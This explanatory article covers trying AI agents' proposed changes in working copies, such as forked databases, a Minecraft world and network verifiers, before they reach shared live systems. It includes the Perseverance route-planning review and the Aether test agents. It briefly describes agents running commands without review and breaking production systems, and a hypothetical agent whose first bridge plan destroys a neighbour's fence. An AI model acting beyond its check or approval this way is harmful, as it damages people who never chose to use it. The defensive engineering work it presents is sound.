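# Testing AI-made changes in a working copy of a shared world

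## How a change is tried in a working copy

A working copy is a separate version of a system where people or programs can try a change without altering the original. Programmers have long edited a copy of a program before merging the result into the version that customers run. Administrators of game servers often build in a private world and paste the finished structure into the public one. Working copies can also serve as a safeguard for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions through software tools. An agent may edit files, update a database, reconfigure a router or write driving commands for a vehicle. The live world is the system the agent finally acts on, meaning the real network, grid, airspace, map or game world that people depend on. A change is a fixed, recorded set of edits that an agent proposes for the live world.

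In a shared world, an agent's errors rarely harm only the person who runs it. An agent that deletes a route from a regional network cuts off customers who didn't choose to use it and have never heard of it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian* that agents write and run commands without human review, so an agent can break a production system before its user notices the mistake.

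Undoing a harmful change afterwards works less often than one might expect, so it cannot always replace a trial. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a report of its edits on the local machine. Restoring the local machine to an earlier state reverts the report but not the database edits. Their system, Planarian, therefore prepares a compensating action to reverse each remote request. Before a database row changes, Planarian saves the old values, and on a rollback it writes them back, starting with the latest edit. It refuses requests that it cannot make reversible. For remote services, the prototype handles only database commands, and its guarantee assumes that no other user affects the data the agent reads and writes, which is by definition untrue in a shared world.

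Some losses have no compensating action. Staff on servers for the block-building game Minecraft use a tool called Prism to reverse players' edits. Prism can restore a diamond block that a player broke, but according to its documentation, there is no reliable way to take the original block back from the player. Physical errors can be even harder to reverse. In 2009 NASA's rover Spirit drove into a sand trap on Mars and never moved again, as the AI company Anthropic recounts in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

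### The trial cycle

A trial begins with a snapshot, a record of the live world's state at one moment. Capturing everything at the same moment is the hard part. If a machine records the files at noon and the database a minute later, the two together can describe a state that never existed. To prevent this, Planarian waits for running commands to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the agent's local processes until it has recorded everything. Nobody can freeze a power grid, so a snapshot of a large live world may contain small inconsistencies, and it starts going out of date immediately.

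The next step is to build the copy. Duplicating everything is slow, so newer tools use copy-on-write, in which the copy starts by pointing to the original data and the system duplicates a piece only when it changes. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe a file system that creates a copy in under 350 microseconds, regardless of the original's size. Database engineers call such a copy a branch, which *BranchBench* (2026) defines as a named, isolated state that can change independently while sharing as much unchanged data as possible with its parent. Speed matters because agents make copies often. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents at the database company Neon created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks.

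The agent then edits the copy, and nothing it does there may affect the live world. Wang and Zheng note that agents also run shell commands, which install packages and alter hidden configuration files, so a copy that tracks only the source code misses some of the changes. Connections to outside services are harder to contain. An agent that works in a copied office system but sends a real email has acted on the live world. Planarian does not let a forked copy use a remote service through it unless that service can branch its own data.

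Once the agent stops, a program lists the differences between the copy and the snapshot. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a database extension that does this row by row, so that an agent can inspect its edits and merge only those it has validated. The research lab Ink & Switch built an equivalent for documents, described in *AI bots in version control*. A bot's edits appear on a branch as highlighted differences, and a human author merges all or some of them. If the edits depend on one another, merging only some of them produces a change that hasn't been tested, so it needs its own trial.

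The list of differences goes to the checks, which are tests that a machine runs on the copy and that return pass or fail. Many checks test an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every change, such as "no line is overloaded". A trial's mechanical evidence consists of the proofs, check results, measurements and lists of differences that machines produce during it, and excludes anyone's judgement that the change is a good idea. A step called the gate blocks the change from the live world until its checks have passed.

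In *CoEnv* (2026), language models write programs for robot arms, and every program must first run in a virtual replica of the workspace. The hardware moves only after a further check finds no collision anywhere in the volume the arms would sweep through. The developers state that this reduces the risk without removing it, and they ran their experiments under human supervision, with barriers and emergency stops. A gate like this can mistakenly let a harmful change through or block a sound one.

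Someone or something must then decide whether to apply the change. *Network Digital Twin based Architecture for AI driven Network Operations*, a draft proposal for computer networks by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), gives that decision to a human operator. The operator states a goal in ordinary language. The agent checks what the operator may change and writes one or more plans. The copy of the network tests each plan's syntax, its meaning and its effect on applications, and returns a report, with a suggested repair if the plan fails. The operator approves the plan or sends it back, and only an approved plan goes to the component that configures real devices. The agent keeps monitoring the network afterwards.

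A change should be applied all at once, because nobody has tested the half-applied state. Wang and Zheng's file system commits all of a copy's edits together. It also keeps the original read-only while copies of it exist, and when one copy commits, the system invalidates the others because they are based on an outdated original. This rules out conflicts, but it would be impractical in most shared worlds because nobody else can edit the original in the meantime.

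In the last step, the operator compares the outcome with the prediction. If they differ, the copy was inaccurate, the live world had changed since the copy was made, or chance affected the result, and the operator needs to find out which.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory went through nearly the whole cycle in December 2025, as described in its *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude planned two routes for the rover Perseverance from orbital images and terrain data. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres two days later, and the laboratory published a map showing the planned and actual routes of the second drive. Anthropic reports that human review also changed the plan.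 The drivers split the route more finely at one narrow corridor because ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side. Anthropic does not mention the simulation in connection with this correction. Two successful drives are little evidence of how often such plans would fail, but they show that the cycle is workable where an error could end a mission.

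### Kinds of copy

Working copies differ in what they reproduce. A model, in the narrow sense, is a formal description, such as a graph of routers and links and the rules routers use to choose paths. A program can analyse it without running the network. A simulation computes behaviour from equations or rules. For example, an air traffic simulation moves each aircraft according to its speed, route and the wind. An emulation runs the same software as the live system on other machines, so it reproduces the software's bugs as well as its intended behaviour. A physical replica is a second set of equipment, such as a laboratory rack of the same routers. Forked data is a copy of the records alone, such as a branch of a database, and it suits changes that affect only the records.

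Copies that reproduce more detail usually cover less of the world. A laboratory may have room for ten real routers but not for ten thousand. A model can cover all ten thousand, but it leaves out the bugs in their software. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) documents such choices in the copy of UK airspace used by Project Bluebird, which the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter run with NATS, the country's main air traffic service. The copy covers the airspace of one control centre between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. It simplifies the busier, lower airspace around London's airports and largely leaves out drones and helicopters. It offers several methods of predicting where an aircraft will go, so users can choose between speed and fidelity according to the task.

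Fidelity is how closely the copy behaves like the live world in the respects that matter for the change. Keane and colleagues distinguish "accuracy", the match with recorded data, from "fidelity", or realism, which includes whether all relevant components are present in enough detail and whether anything violates a physical law. Both matter for a trial, and both depend on the question. A copy of a game world that shows every colour correctly but gets the timing of signals wrong is good enough for testing a mural but not a machine. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) uses "fit for purpose" for a copy whose detail suits the decision and the available computing power.

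A digital twin is a working copy that regularly takes in data from the live world and can predict what a change would do. The term emerged at NASA around 2010, and the National Academies acknowledge that it still has no agreed definition. In their own definition, they emphasize that data from the physical system update the copy and that the copy's predictions guide changes to the physical system. A one-off copy gets no updates, so it becomes less accurate as the live world changes, though this may not matter for a single edit that goes live within minutes. A twin stays current, but its users can never finish testing it, because the system, the sensors and the model keep changing. The National Academies say that validation, the test of whether a model represents the real world well enough for its intended use, may therefore have to be continual.

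Testing a fixed change is also different from testing the agent that made it. The Mars routes were fixed changes. The engineers tested a particular set of commands and sent commands to the rover only after the review, so they did not need to know how Claude might plan another route. Project Bluebird tests agents. Its AI air traffic controllers must respond to aircraft as they move, so the researchers can't test a list of their instructions in advance. They instead assess the agents in many situations, with a framework inspired by the basic course for human trainees. A good result is evidence of how an agent tends to behave, but its next instruction in a real sector is still untested. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, recommends a middle course, in which a sandbox or twin runs in step with the physical plant and returns counterexamples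 before any command reaches it. Each action can then be tested individually, provided that the copy is fast enough.

### A bridge in Minecraft

Minecraft is a convenient example because its world consists of blocks at whole-number coordinates and a server can run an exact duplicate of it. Language models already build in Minecraft, and *MineCEraft* (2026) evaluates them as construction engineers that place and remove blocks by command.

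Suppose a player on a shared server asks an agent to build a 30-block bridge across a river and move a path so that it leads to the bridge. The old path runs from a village gate to a disused jetty. It passes one block from a door that is opened by redstone, the game's equivalent of electrical wiring.

The administrator first makes the copy. Modrinth's *Sandboxes* page describes an add-on that duplicates a world with one click and can later copy the original again to pick up new changes. It works only for single-player worlds. On a server, the administrator can briefly stop the game, duplicate the world's folder, and open the duplicate on a private server. Copying only the affected region is quicker, and WorldEdit's *Clipboard* guide explains how to do it. WorldEdit, a widely used building tool, copies box-shaped regions and leaves out creatures and biomes (the game's climate zones) unless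 the user asks for them. Here the administrator duplicates the whole world and restricts the agent to a box: x from 90 to 149, y (the height) from 55 to 84, and z from 196 to 225. The box contains 60 × 30 × 30, or 54,000, block positions.

The agent's first attempt leads the path straight through a neighbour's garden and removes two fence posts. The first check, described below, fails, and the gate blocks the change. The agent tries again on a fresh copy and goes around the garden. A program compares the 54,000 positions before and after and finds 58 differences:

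| Where | Removed | Added | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| x 110–139, y 64, z 215 (bridge) | air | planks | 30 |
| x 100, y 64, z 206–215 (new path, first stretch) | grass | path | 10 |
| x 101–109, y 64, z 215 (new path, second stretch) | grass | path | 9 |
| x 101–109, y 64, z 205 (old path) | path | grass | 9 |

The first check is that the change removes no other player's blocks. CoreProtect, a logging add-on with a page on Bukkit, records who placed and who removed each block. The check uses this log to look up who placed each block that the change removes. The 19 grass blocks are natural terrain and have no entry, and the log lists the nine old path blocks as placed by the player who requested the bridge, so the check passes. However, the check depends on the log being complete. A wall built before the server installed the add-on would also have no entry, and the check would wrongly treat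 it as terrain.

The second check is that the path still connects the village to the far bank. A program starts at the gate, at x 100 and z 205, and repeatedly steps to any neighbouring path or plank block with enough free space above it for a player. It reaches the existing path on the far bank, at x 140 and z 215, after 50 steps: 19 along the new path, 30 across the bridge and one onto the bank. If a single plank were missing, the search would stop partway across the river and the check would fail.

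Minecraft's release notes describe a built-in test system that can be used for the third check, that the door still works. The tester saves the door and its surroundings from the edited copy as a structure file and adds special test blocks. One block sends a redstone pulse when the test starts. Another ends the test as a success when it receives power, and the tester wires it to receive power when the door opens. The test fails if the power does not arrive within a set number of ticks, the game's small time steps. By default, the system replaces the area around the structure with stone and encloses the test in invisible barriers, so anything the door needs from outside the saved structure has to be part of the test.

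All three checks pass, and the administrator approves. Each of the four rows in the table describes a thin box, which the administrator can save as a file, load on the live server and paste at its original coordinates. Pasting the whole box instead would overwrite all 54,000 positions, including anything players had altered since the snapshot. WorldEdit has options for pasting at the original coordinates and for marking the target area before pasting anything. It can also skip the air in a saved region. That would be harmless here, but it would spoil a change that removes blocks, since the old blocks would stay where the copy has air.

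Finally, a comparison tool such as Litematica, an add-on on CurseForge, checks the result against a saved structure and highlights missing, extra and wrong blocks. WorldEdit's *Snapshots* guide explains how to undo a bad change by restoring a selected region from a dated backup while the server keeps running. This also erases whatever other players have built in the region since the backup. *Minecraft WorldEdit Building Workflows 2026*, a guide from the hosting company Supercraft, recommends much the same routine for human builders: work in a staging area, save the result, paste it in small sections on a busy server and keep a rollback ready.

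### Gaps that an exact copy leaves

In this example every block in the copy matches the live world at the time of the snapshot. The bridge can still cause trouble.

Some events in the game depend on chance. Crops grow at random moments, and lightning can set wood on fire. A single run of the copy shows one possible course of events, and the live world will follow another. Minecraft's test system partly allows for this. A tester can set the weather to thunder, fix the time of day, and require a certain number of successes in a certain number of attempts. These numbers matter, because if a test requires only one success in ten attempts, a door that opens once and jams nine times will pass. A separate verification mode runs each test 100 times in each of the four orientations.

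The test can also miss failures that occur when only part of a machine is running. To save computing power, the game divides the world into chunks, columns of 16 by 16 blocks, and fully computes only those near players or otherwise kept active. *Redstone fails to load chunks*, a player's report on the game's bug tracker, Mojira, describes a signal that stops at the edge of the loaded area. Another report to Mojang, the game's developer, describes a redstone door on the border between two chunks, with a lever two chunks away. With a short viewing distance, pulling the lever activated only half of the mechanism and broke the door, which had to be repaired by hand. The door in the bridge example also stands on a chunk border, at z 208. Everything around it was loaded during the test, but on the live server someone may trigger it from far away, or the server may shut down while it is moving.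 Mojira's *MC-296731* explains that a machine spanning several chunks can break when those chunks do not all restart together. The test covered neither condition, even though the copy had the right blocks. A more careful tester would repeat the door check with half of the mechanism unloaded, and again with a server restart while the door is moving.

The shared world can also change after the snapshot. Another player may have built a boathouse on the riverbank since then, and the tested planks would now run through its wall. The copy doesn't contain the boathouse, so none of the three checks can detect the collision.

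The neighbours may also dislike the bridge. It may spoil a view, or bring visitors to a bank that its owners chose because it was hard to reach. The ownership check established that the bridge removes nobody's blocks, but it didn't cover whether the people who live there agree to it.

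## Exhaustive checks on a model of a computer network

In the bridge example, a program followed one path from the village gate to the far bank. Computer networks allow a more thorough check, because a program can work out where every possible packet would go without sending any. Engineers call this network verification, and it comes closer to a mathematical proof than any other evidence a trial can produce.

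A packet is a small unit of data. Its header is a string of bits that includes the packet's source and destination addresses. In IPv4, the older of the two versions of the Internet Protocol in use, an address has 32 bits, and engineers write it as four numbers from 0 to 255. A prefix is a block of addresses that share their first bits. The prefix 10.1.2.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits and leaves 8 free, so it covers 256 addresses, from 10.1.2.0 to 10.1.2.255.

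Routers pass packets on through the network. Each has a forwarding table, which lists prefixes and the outgoing link for each. The router sends a packet out on the link listed for the most specific prefix that matches the packet's destination. Many routers also have filters, which are ordered lists of rules that permit or deny packets. The router applies the first rule that matches the packet.

### Packets as sets

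A header of L bits can take 2^L values, far too many to test one at a time. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) calculates with whole sets of packets instead. It ignores what the bits mean and writes a set as a pattern of 0, 1 and x, where x stands for either value. With 8-bit headers, the pattern 100xxxxx stands for 32 headers. A program can intersect two patterns by comparing them bit by bit. Where one has an x, the result takes the other's bit. If one has a 0 where the other has a 1, no packet belongs to both. Unions and differences follow similar rules.

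The program models each device as a function on these sets. The function takes a header *h* that arrives at port *p* and returns the packet's header and port as it leaves. It returns several such pairs if the device copies the packet, a different header if the device rewrites addresses, and the empty set if the device drops the packet. Another function moves packets along the links between devices. The program applies the two functions in turn to follow a whole set of packets through the network, one hop at a time.

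To find out whether host *a* can reach host *b*, the program starts at *a* with the set of all possible headers, written as a pattern of all x's, pushes it along every path and checks what arrives at *b*. If nothing arrives, no packet can get through. If something does, the program runs the functions backwards to find the headers that *a* would have to send. Dead ends, which Kazemian and colleagues call black holes, show up where a function returns the empty set for packets that should have continued.

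To find loops, the program starts with the all-x set at each port in turn and reports a loop when any part of the set returns to that port. Some loops end because a device on the way rewrites the header, so the program compares the returned set with the original headers that produced it. If the two sets have nothing in common, the packets will not go round again. If the returned set lies wholly inside the original one, the packets will circulate forever. If the sets partly overlap, the program repeats the comparison on the overlap until it reaches one of these two results.

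The devices' rules split the sets into smaller pieces. In the worst case the pieces multiply at every hop, but Kazemian and colleagues argue that in a real network most pieces match only a few rules, so the work stays manageable. They tested this on Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 filter rules. On a laptop, their tool took 151 seconds to build the functions and 560 seconds to look for loops from 30 ports. It found 12 loops in which packets would circle forever if a counter in the header didn't limit their hops. The loops arose between virtual networks whose safeguards prevented loops only within each network.

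The researchers also simulated a typing error. Stanford's routers had a rule that discarded packets for unused addresses in a /14 block, and the researchers narrowed it to a /16. Packets for the addresses left out would then bounce between the university and its internet provider. The tool found the loop in under ten minutes, and its output led the researchers to the faulty line.

### A filter with one rule too many

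Suppose a filter protects a group of servers. Its only rule, "permit 10.1.2.0/24", matches on destination address, and the router drops any packet that doesn't match it. An operator asks an agent to block some old test machines elsewhere in the 10.x range. The agent inserts "deny 10.0.0.0/8" above the existing rule.

| Rule | Destinations it matches, in bits | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| permit 10.1.2.0/24 | 00001010 00000001 00000010 xxxxxxxx | 256 |
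| deny 10.0.0.0/8 | 00001010 xxxxxxxx xxxxxxxx xxxxxxxx | 16,777,216 |

Before the change, the filter lets through the permitted set, P. Afterwards, the rule denying the set D comes first, so the filter lets through only P − D, the addresses in P that are not in D. Every address in P begins with the bits 00001010, and every address that begins with those bits is in D, so P − D is empty.

The program then subtracts the new permitted set from the old one to find the destinations that lost access. These are exactly the 256 addresses in P, from 10.1.2.0 to 10.1.2.255. The opposite subtraction shows that no destinations gained access. The other 16,776,960 addresses in the deny rule do not appear because the router was already dropping packets sent to them. A tester who tried random IPv4 addresses would hit one of the 256 about once in 16.8 million attempts.

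### Comparing the network before and after

The same subtraction works for a whole network. Batfish, an open-source verifier, reads router configurations and computes the resulting forwarding tables. Its differential reachability query compares the paths of all possible packets in two snapshots and returns those that differ, according to *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025). They tried the query on a six-router network in which they had shut down one routing session, and it correctly returned the connections that this had cut.

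In a large network, the list of differences can be too long to read. At the cloud provider studied in *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), it ranged from tens of entries to more than 10,000, while an experienced engineer could check only tens a day. One change there took four attempts over three weeks. The engineers wanted traffic from region A to region D to stop passing through region B. Their first attempt had no effect, because the routers in B announced their route with a high preference that A's engineers did not know about. The second moved the traffic, but a typo also diverted other traffic. After correcting the typo in the third attempt, the engineers saw that the traffic was still entering B further along, because of an old mistake in the link costs. The same thing had happened on the second attempt, but they had missed it among the other differences.

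Xu and colleagues let the engineer write down the intended difference instead. A specification in their language, Rela, names a zone of paths and what should happen to them, such as "replace this path with that one", and requires everything else to stay the same. The program treats each path as a string of locations and checks whether the old and new sets of strings differ as specified. If they don't, it returns the traffic and paths that violate the specification.

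The specification for the three-week change is about ten lines long, although the change moved more than 100,000 flows (streams of packets between the same endpoints). Without the comparison with the old network, the engineer would have to list the current path of all the traffic that should not move. For high-risk changes to a backbone of more than 1,000 routers, 93% of the specifications needed fewer than ten terms, and Rela checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes.

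Relational NetKAT, a formal language from 2026, expresses the same idea as an equation. It describes a network by its traces, which record a packet and its location at each step. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) gives the example of a change that reroutes every trace passing through a location B and leaves all other traces as they are. Applying this relation to the existing network gives the intended new one. The definition of the change therefore includes the "no other change" rule, so nobody has to remember a separate test for it.

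### What the proof covers

The result for the filter is a proof, within the model, about whether packets can get through. The calculation covers every header, so the result has no sampling error. It does not show how quickly packets arrive. The model consists of the tables, filters and links in the snapshot, and rules for how devices use them.

An edit to a filter changes this model directly, but many changes act indirectly, because routers fill their own tables by exchanging messages. In the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), for example, they announce the prefixes they can reach. If an agent edits a routing policy, the new tables do not exist yet, so the verifier has to predict them. If the prediction is wrong, even an exhaustive search of the tables can give a wrong answer.

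The prediction also assumes particular conditions, such as which links are working. To cover every combination of three failures among 1,000 links, a simulator would need more than 166 million runs. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) explains how Hoyan, the verifier that the Chinese company Alibaba built for its global network, avoids separate runs for each combination. Hoyan attaches to each route a formula specifying which links must work for the route to exist. It discards formulas that are impossible or that require more failures than the operator wants to consider. With up to three failures, Hoyan kept only 2% of the formulas on average and could verify the whole network in about four hours.

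Such a proof normally concerns the settled state, after the routers have stopped exchanging updates. Packets may still get lost in the seconds or minutes before that.

### Unstated properties and overloaded links

A verifier checks only the properties it is given. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye et al., 2025) describes an operator at Alibaba who specified the desired effects of a change correctly but left out "others do not change". The change passed Hoyan's check and went live, but it also altered other routes, and the operators had to reverse it. Hoyan's developers now add the missing clause by default in some cases.

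Checking reachability doesn't show whether a link will overload, because that depends on how much traffic the link carries. After Hoyan began to catch most reachability errors, overload became one of the main causes of failed changes, so from 2020 Alibaba also simulated traffic. The simulation sends recorded flows, now numbering in the billions, through the predicted tables and adds up the load on each link. The result applies to the recorded demand, so a link that passed the check may still overload if demand rises the next day.

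One case shows how the checks complement each other. An operator wanted traffic for a list of IPv6 prefixes, the newer kind of address, to leave through a different internet provider. Hoyan confirmed that it would, but the load simulation showed that the change would overload the links to the new provider. The operator then added a requirement that other routes not change, and Hoyan found that all the other IPv6 prefixes had moved too. The operator had typed "ip-prefix" instead of "ipv6-prefix". On that vendor's routers, "ip-prefix" checks only IPv4 addresses and lets every IPv6 address through.

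### Errors in the verifier

Router manufacturers interpret the same standards differently and rarely document every detail. The filter example assumes one such detail, that the router drops packets that match no rule. Ye and colleagues found that this default varies by vendor, and that the difference potentially affected 87.5% of the devices in Alibaba's network. If the router in the example permitted unmatched packets, the agent's rule would cut off all 16,777,216 addresses in 10.0.0.0/8, but a verifier that assumed the router dropped them would still return 256.

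Alibaba measured how much such errors matter by comparing Hoyan's predictions with the tables in real routers. At first, for half of the prefixes, at most half of the predictions were correct. The developers traced the mismatches to their causes, including eight major differences between vendors, and corrected the model. Six months later, all the predictions were correct for 95% of the prefixes. However, the developers compared only situations that occurred in the live network, so this figure is weaker evidence that Hoyan would correctly predict the effects of an agent's change that uses a feature in a new way.

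The work did not end there. Yuan and colleagues report 16 further vendor differences, and they classify the causes of the inaccuracies they found between September 2022 and March 2023:

| Source of the inaccuracy | Share |
|---|---|
| Monitoring data: missing routes, inconsistent topology, wrong traffic volumes | 53.9% |
| Preparing the input: misread configurations, wrongly selected routes | 19.2% |
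| The simulation: programming flaws, vendor differences, unsupported features, unpredictable outcomes | 19.2% |
| Unknown | 7.7% |

By then more than half of the problems were in the data that described the live network, and better rules for router behaviour would not have fixed them. Alibaba reports that misconfiguration's share of its network incidents fell from 56% to 5% with Hoyan's help. That share could also have fallen because other incidents became more common, so the drop suggests that the verifier is useful but doesn't measure how often it is right.

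Batfish has a similar history. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the 2015 paper that introduced it, describes many violations in the configurations of two large university networks, most of which the operators confirmed as errors. In 2023, *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, by Brown, Fogel and colleagues, reported that Batfish had become a thousand times faster and could analyze networks with thousands of devices within minutes. Representing real networks accurately has proved harder. Krentsel and colleagues count more than 800 issues that users filed over seven years about Batfish's network model and its reading of configurations. When they gave it 1,500 configurations from Google's live network in 2025, it failed to process any of them because they used features it did not support.

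In a test with three routers in a row, Batfish reported that packets from the second to the first would be lost, but the real router software delivered them. Batfish had ignored a line that assigned an address because it accepts that line only after another command. This was a false alarm, which blocks a sound change, though the refusal is at least visible. The same kind of error can also produce a false pass and let a harmful change through.

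*Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann et al., 2021) searches for such errors systematically. It generates valid configurations, including rare combinations of commands, and compares the verifier's output with that of real router software. When the outputs differ, it removes commands until only those that trigger the error remain. It found several new bugs in each of three well-known tools, and the developers confirmed most of them.

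### Running the real router software

An operator can emulate the network with the manufacturers' own software instead of relying on a model of router behaviour. Microsoft did this at scale with CrystalNet, which it presented in 2017. *REAL* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that CrystalNet could emulate about 4,000 devices in around 30 minutes, but needed 2,000 to 4,000 processors and 4 to 8 terabytes of memory. Batfish handled about 3,000 devices in under five minutes with 10 processors and 64 gigabytes of memory. *Aether* (2026), which tests AI agents on routing changes, describes the same trade-off between fidelity and scale. Alibaba decided against emulation in 2020, partly because of the cost and partly because it could not get software images from every manufacturer.

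Krentsel and colleagues argue that this has changed, since nearly all major manufacturers now supply their software in containers, a lightweight form of packaging. They propose "model-free verification", in which emulated routers load the proposed configurations and exchange messages until their tables stop changing. A verifier then searches these tables exhaustively, as in header space analysis. The name is slightly misleading because the verifier still uses a model of forwarding, though nobody has to predict the tables.

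In a survey of 30 network engineers, the same researchers found that missing support for protocols or features was the most common obstacle to using verifiers. Emulation removes this obstacle wherever the manufacturer's image supports the feature. It also reproduces software bugs, which can be serious. In Google's network, one manufacturer's router once sent an unusual but valid BGP announcement that crashed the routing process on another manufacturer's router and caused a partial outage. Xia and colleagues found a timing bug in the open-source routing software FRRouting while emulating it, and a maintainer confirmed the bug. Simulators can't find this bug because they don't model the program's parallel threads.

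Emulation covers fewer conditions than exhaustive checks on a model. Each run shows one outcome for one set of working links and outside announcements, and some outcomes depend on which message arrives first. Ye and colleagues describe a planned change at Alibaba that would have sent traffic to the intended neighbour if one announcement arrived first and to a different neighbour otherwise. Hoyan found both outcomes because it represented the routers' choices as logical formulas, which had two solutions. A single emulation would have shown only one outcome, possibly the intended one. Krentsel and colleagues suggest repeated runs, but they consider how to search the possible orders efficiently an open problem. Emulation can also miss bugs that appear only after a router has been running for a long time.

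In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) prefer to keep the models and have AI agents maintain them. One agent edits the verifier, and a program compares the verifier's predictions with a trusted reference, such as emulated routers. Every mismatch goes back to the first agent for repair, while another agent reads the new code and writes harder tests. In six runs, the agents added three unsupported features to a verifier for $19 to $42 per run, and each final version passed all of its 544 to 648 tests. For one feature, the agents first followed the published standard, but tests showed that the reference performed the steps in a different order, and the agents changed the code to match.

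A repaired verifier can again check many conditions at once, which emulation cannot. But the tests cover only particular cases, and the researchers acknowledge that errors may remain elsewhere. For two of the three features, the reference was Batfish rather than emulated routers, so a verifier that matches it could be repeating Batfish's mistakes.

### Copying part of a network

Emulating everything may still be too expensive, so an operator may want to copy only the region around a change. Routers at the edge of the copy still need announcements from neighbours outside it, so the operator replaces those neighbours with programs that replay recorded announcements. Krentsel and colleagues did this for a 30-router part of Google's network, with routers from several manufacturers and millions of recorded routes from each BGP neighbour. The software took 12 to 17 minutes to start, and the routing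 tables then settled in about three minutes.

A recording can't respond to the change being tested. If the change makes the copied region withdraw a route, the real neighbours might choose another path and announce it back, but the replay would continue as before. To catch this, the operator can compare the announcements that leave the region before and after the change. If they are identical, the outside routers receive the same information as before, so the recording remains valid. If they differ, the operator should enlarge the region to include the routers that would react and repeat the trial. The same applies to traffic load, since a change can push traffic onto links outside the copy even when every destination remains reachable.

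Copying only the routers that the agent edits is also risky. Of the change risks that Hoyan detected in 2024, 15.6% came from existing mistakes on routers outside the planned change. These mistakes had been harmless until the change activated them.

The network engineer Ivan Pepelnjak argues in *Network Digital Twins Work Best in PowerPoint* that searching for a representative part is futile in most networks. Such a part must include every variation in the devices' configurations, which may mean the whole network if it has grown for decades. Pepelnjak thinks operators who want a twin are often solving the wrong problem and should first standardize their services and clean up the configurations. A small laboratory with one example of each role and connection is then enough. Operators also need to write the tests, which many have not done. Pepelnjak still considers virtual laboratories much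 better than hoping that a change will work.

Work on emulation and relational verification addresses part of this. If only the whole network is representative, copying all of it is now more realistic. Krentsel and colleagues ran 1,000 emulated devices on 17 machines, and Xia and colleagues fitted about 3,000 routers into 256 gigabytes of memory by keeping idle ones out of it. The operator also doesn't need a complete list of tests, because a comparison with the old network can detect unintended changes in paths nobody thought to test. The engineer still has to state what the change should do, and standardized configurations make that easier.

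Pepelnjak's warning about quirks in the forwarding hardware still holds. Google once had a router on which a hardware fault kept expected entries out of the forwarding memory. An emulation of the router's software would have produced the correct table, so it would not have revealed the fault.

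## Experiments with AI agents that test routing changes

A verifier checks only what an engineer specifies, as the Alibaba operator who left out "others do not change" found. Engineers at Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecom company, have tried letting language models choose the tests. Their system, Aether, reads a description of a planned change, chooses tests for it, and runs them on a copy of the network. *Aether*, their April 2026 paper, is as far as they know the first systematic assessment of AI agents in this role. A person or another program writes the change, and Aether's agents examine the result.

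### Five agents and a map of the network

Aether's copy is a digital twin built around a database called the network digital map. The map stores routers, links, routes, filters and settings as a graph, and data from the live network update it periodically. When someone proposes a change, the twin creates a second snapshot with the new configurations. Conventional tools then test this snapshot or compare it with the current one. Batfish checks reachability, loops and filters. A traffic simulator and a neural network each estimate delay and packet loss, and another tool looks for unusual settings. The developers plan to add emulation, but this version has none, so its findings about routes depend on Batfish's model of the routers.

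Five agents work with the twin, all of them running on OpenAI's model GPT-4o:

| Agent | Task | Errors the developers found |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Talks to the user and passes work to the other agents | No separate assessment |
| Impact assessment | Predicts which devices a change will affect and whether to expect downtime | Sometimes missed information |
| Test planner | Writes the list of tests | Sometimes missed tests for less common problems or added unnecessary ones |
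| Query | Turns questions in ordinary language into database queries on the map | Looked in the wrong place or misread the results |
| Test executor | Picks a tool for each test, runs it and reports the result | Set the tools' parameters wrongly |

Suppose an engineer wants to tighten a firewall. The planner might write the test "the office network can still reach the mail server". Once the new configuration is ready, the executor gets the two addresses from the query agent, passes them to Batfish and records the answer. The language models choose the test and interpret the result, while Batfish computes where the packets would go. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, recommends this division of labour. According to the survey, language models should rarely decide what is true of a network, and are more useful for turning an engineer's intent into queries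 and sending proposed changes through verifiers.

Aether only partly follows this division. For some tests, the executor asks the query agent what the map contains, so a badly written query can determine the result. These tests were much less reliable than those that used a verification tool.

The engineers receive a report and decide whether to deploy the change, which seems to match what operators want. Cisco's Tom Foottit says in RCR Wireless' *The Agentic Network* (2026) that most of the company's customers want to validate a system's recommendation before implementing it.

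### Sixteen changes, tested repeatedly

The developers designed eight scenarios, each with one sound and one faulty version of the change. A network expert prepared the inputs and reference answers with help from generative AI. A language model reworded each request in three ways to see whether the phrasing mattered, and Aether tested every combination ten times. Including the original wording, the full design has 640 runs, all on the same 16 changes.

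Aether blocks a change if any test fails. In the table below, detection is the share of faulty changes that it blocked, and precision is the share of its blocks that were justified. The last column counts only the test that can catch the main fault.

| Scenario and fault | Detection | Precision, all tests | Precision, main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router maintenance: error in a backup path | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
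| Firewall update: policy violation | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Filter rewrite: new rules not equivalent to the old | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Packet size limits: mismatch between devices | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Virtual network migration: devices out of step | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Move to another provider link: service too poor | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Route exchange between two domains: loop | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
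| Route summarization: black hole | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

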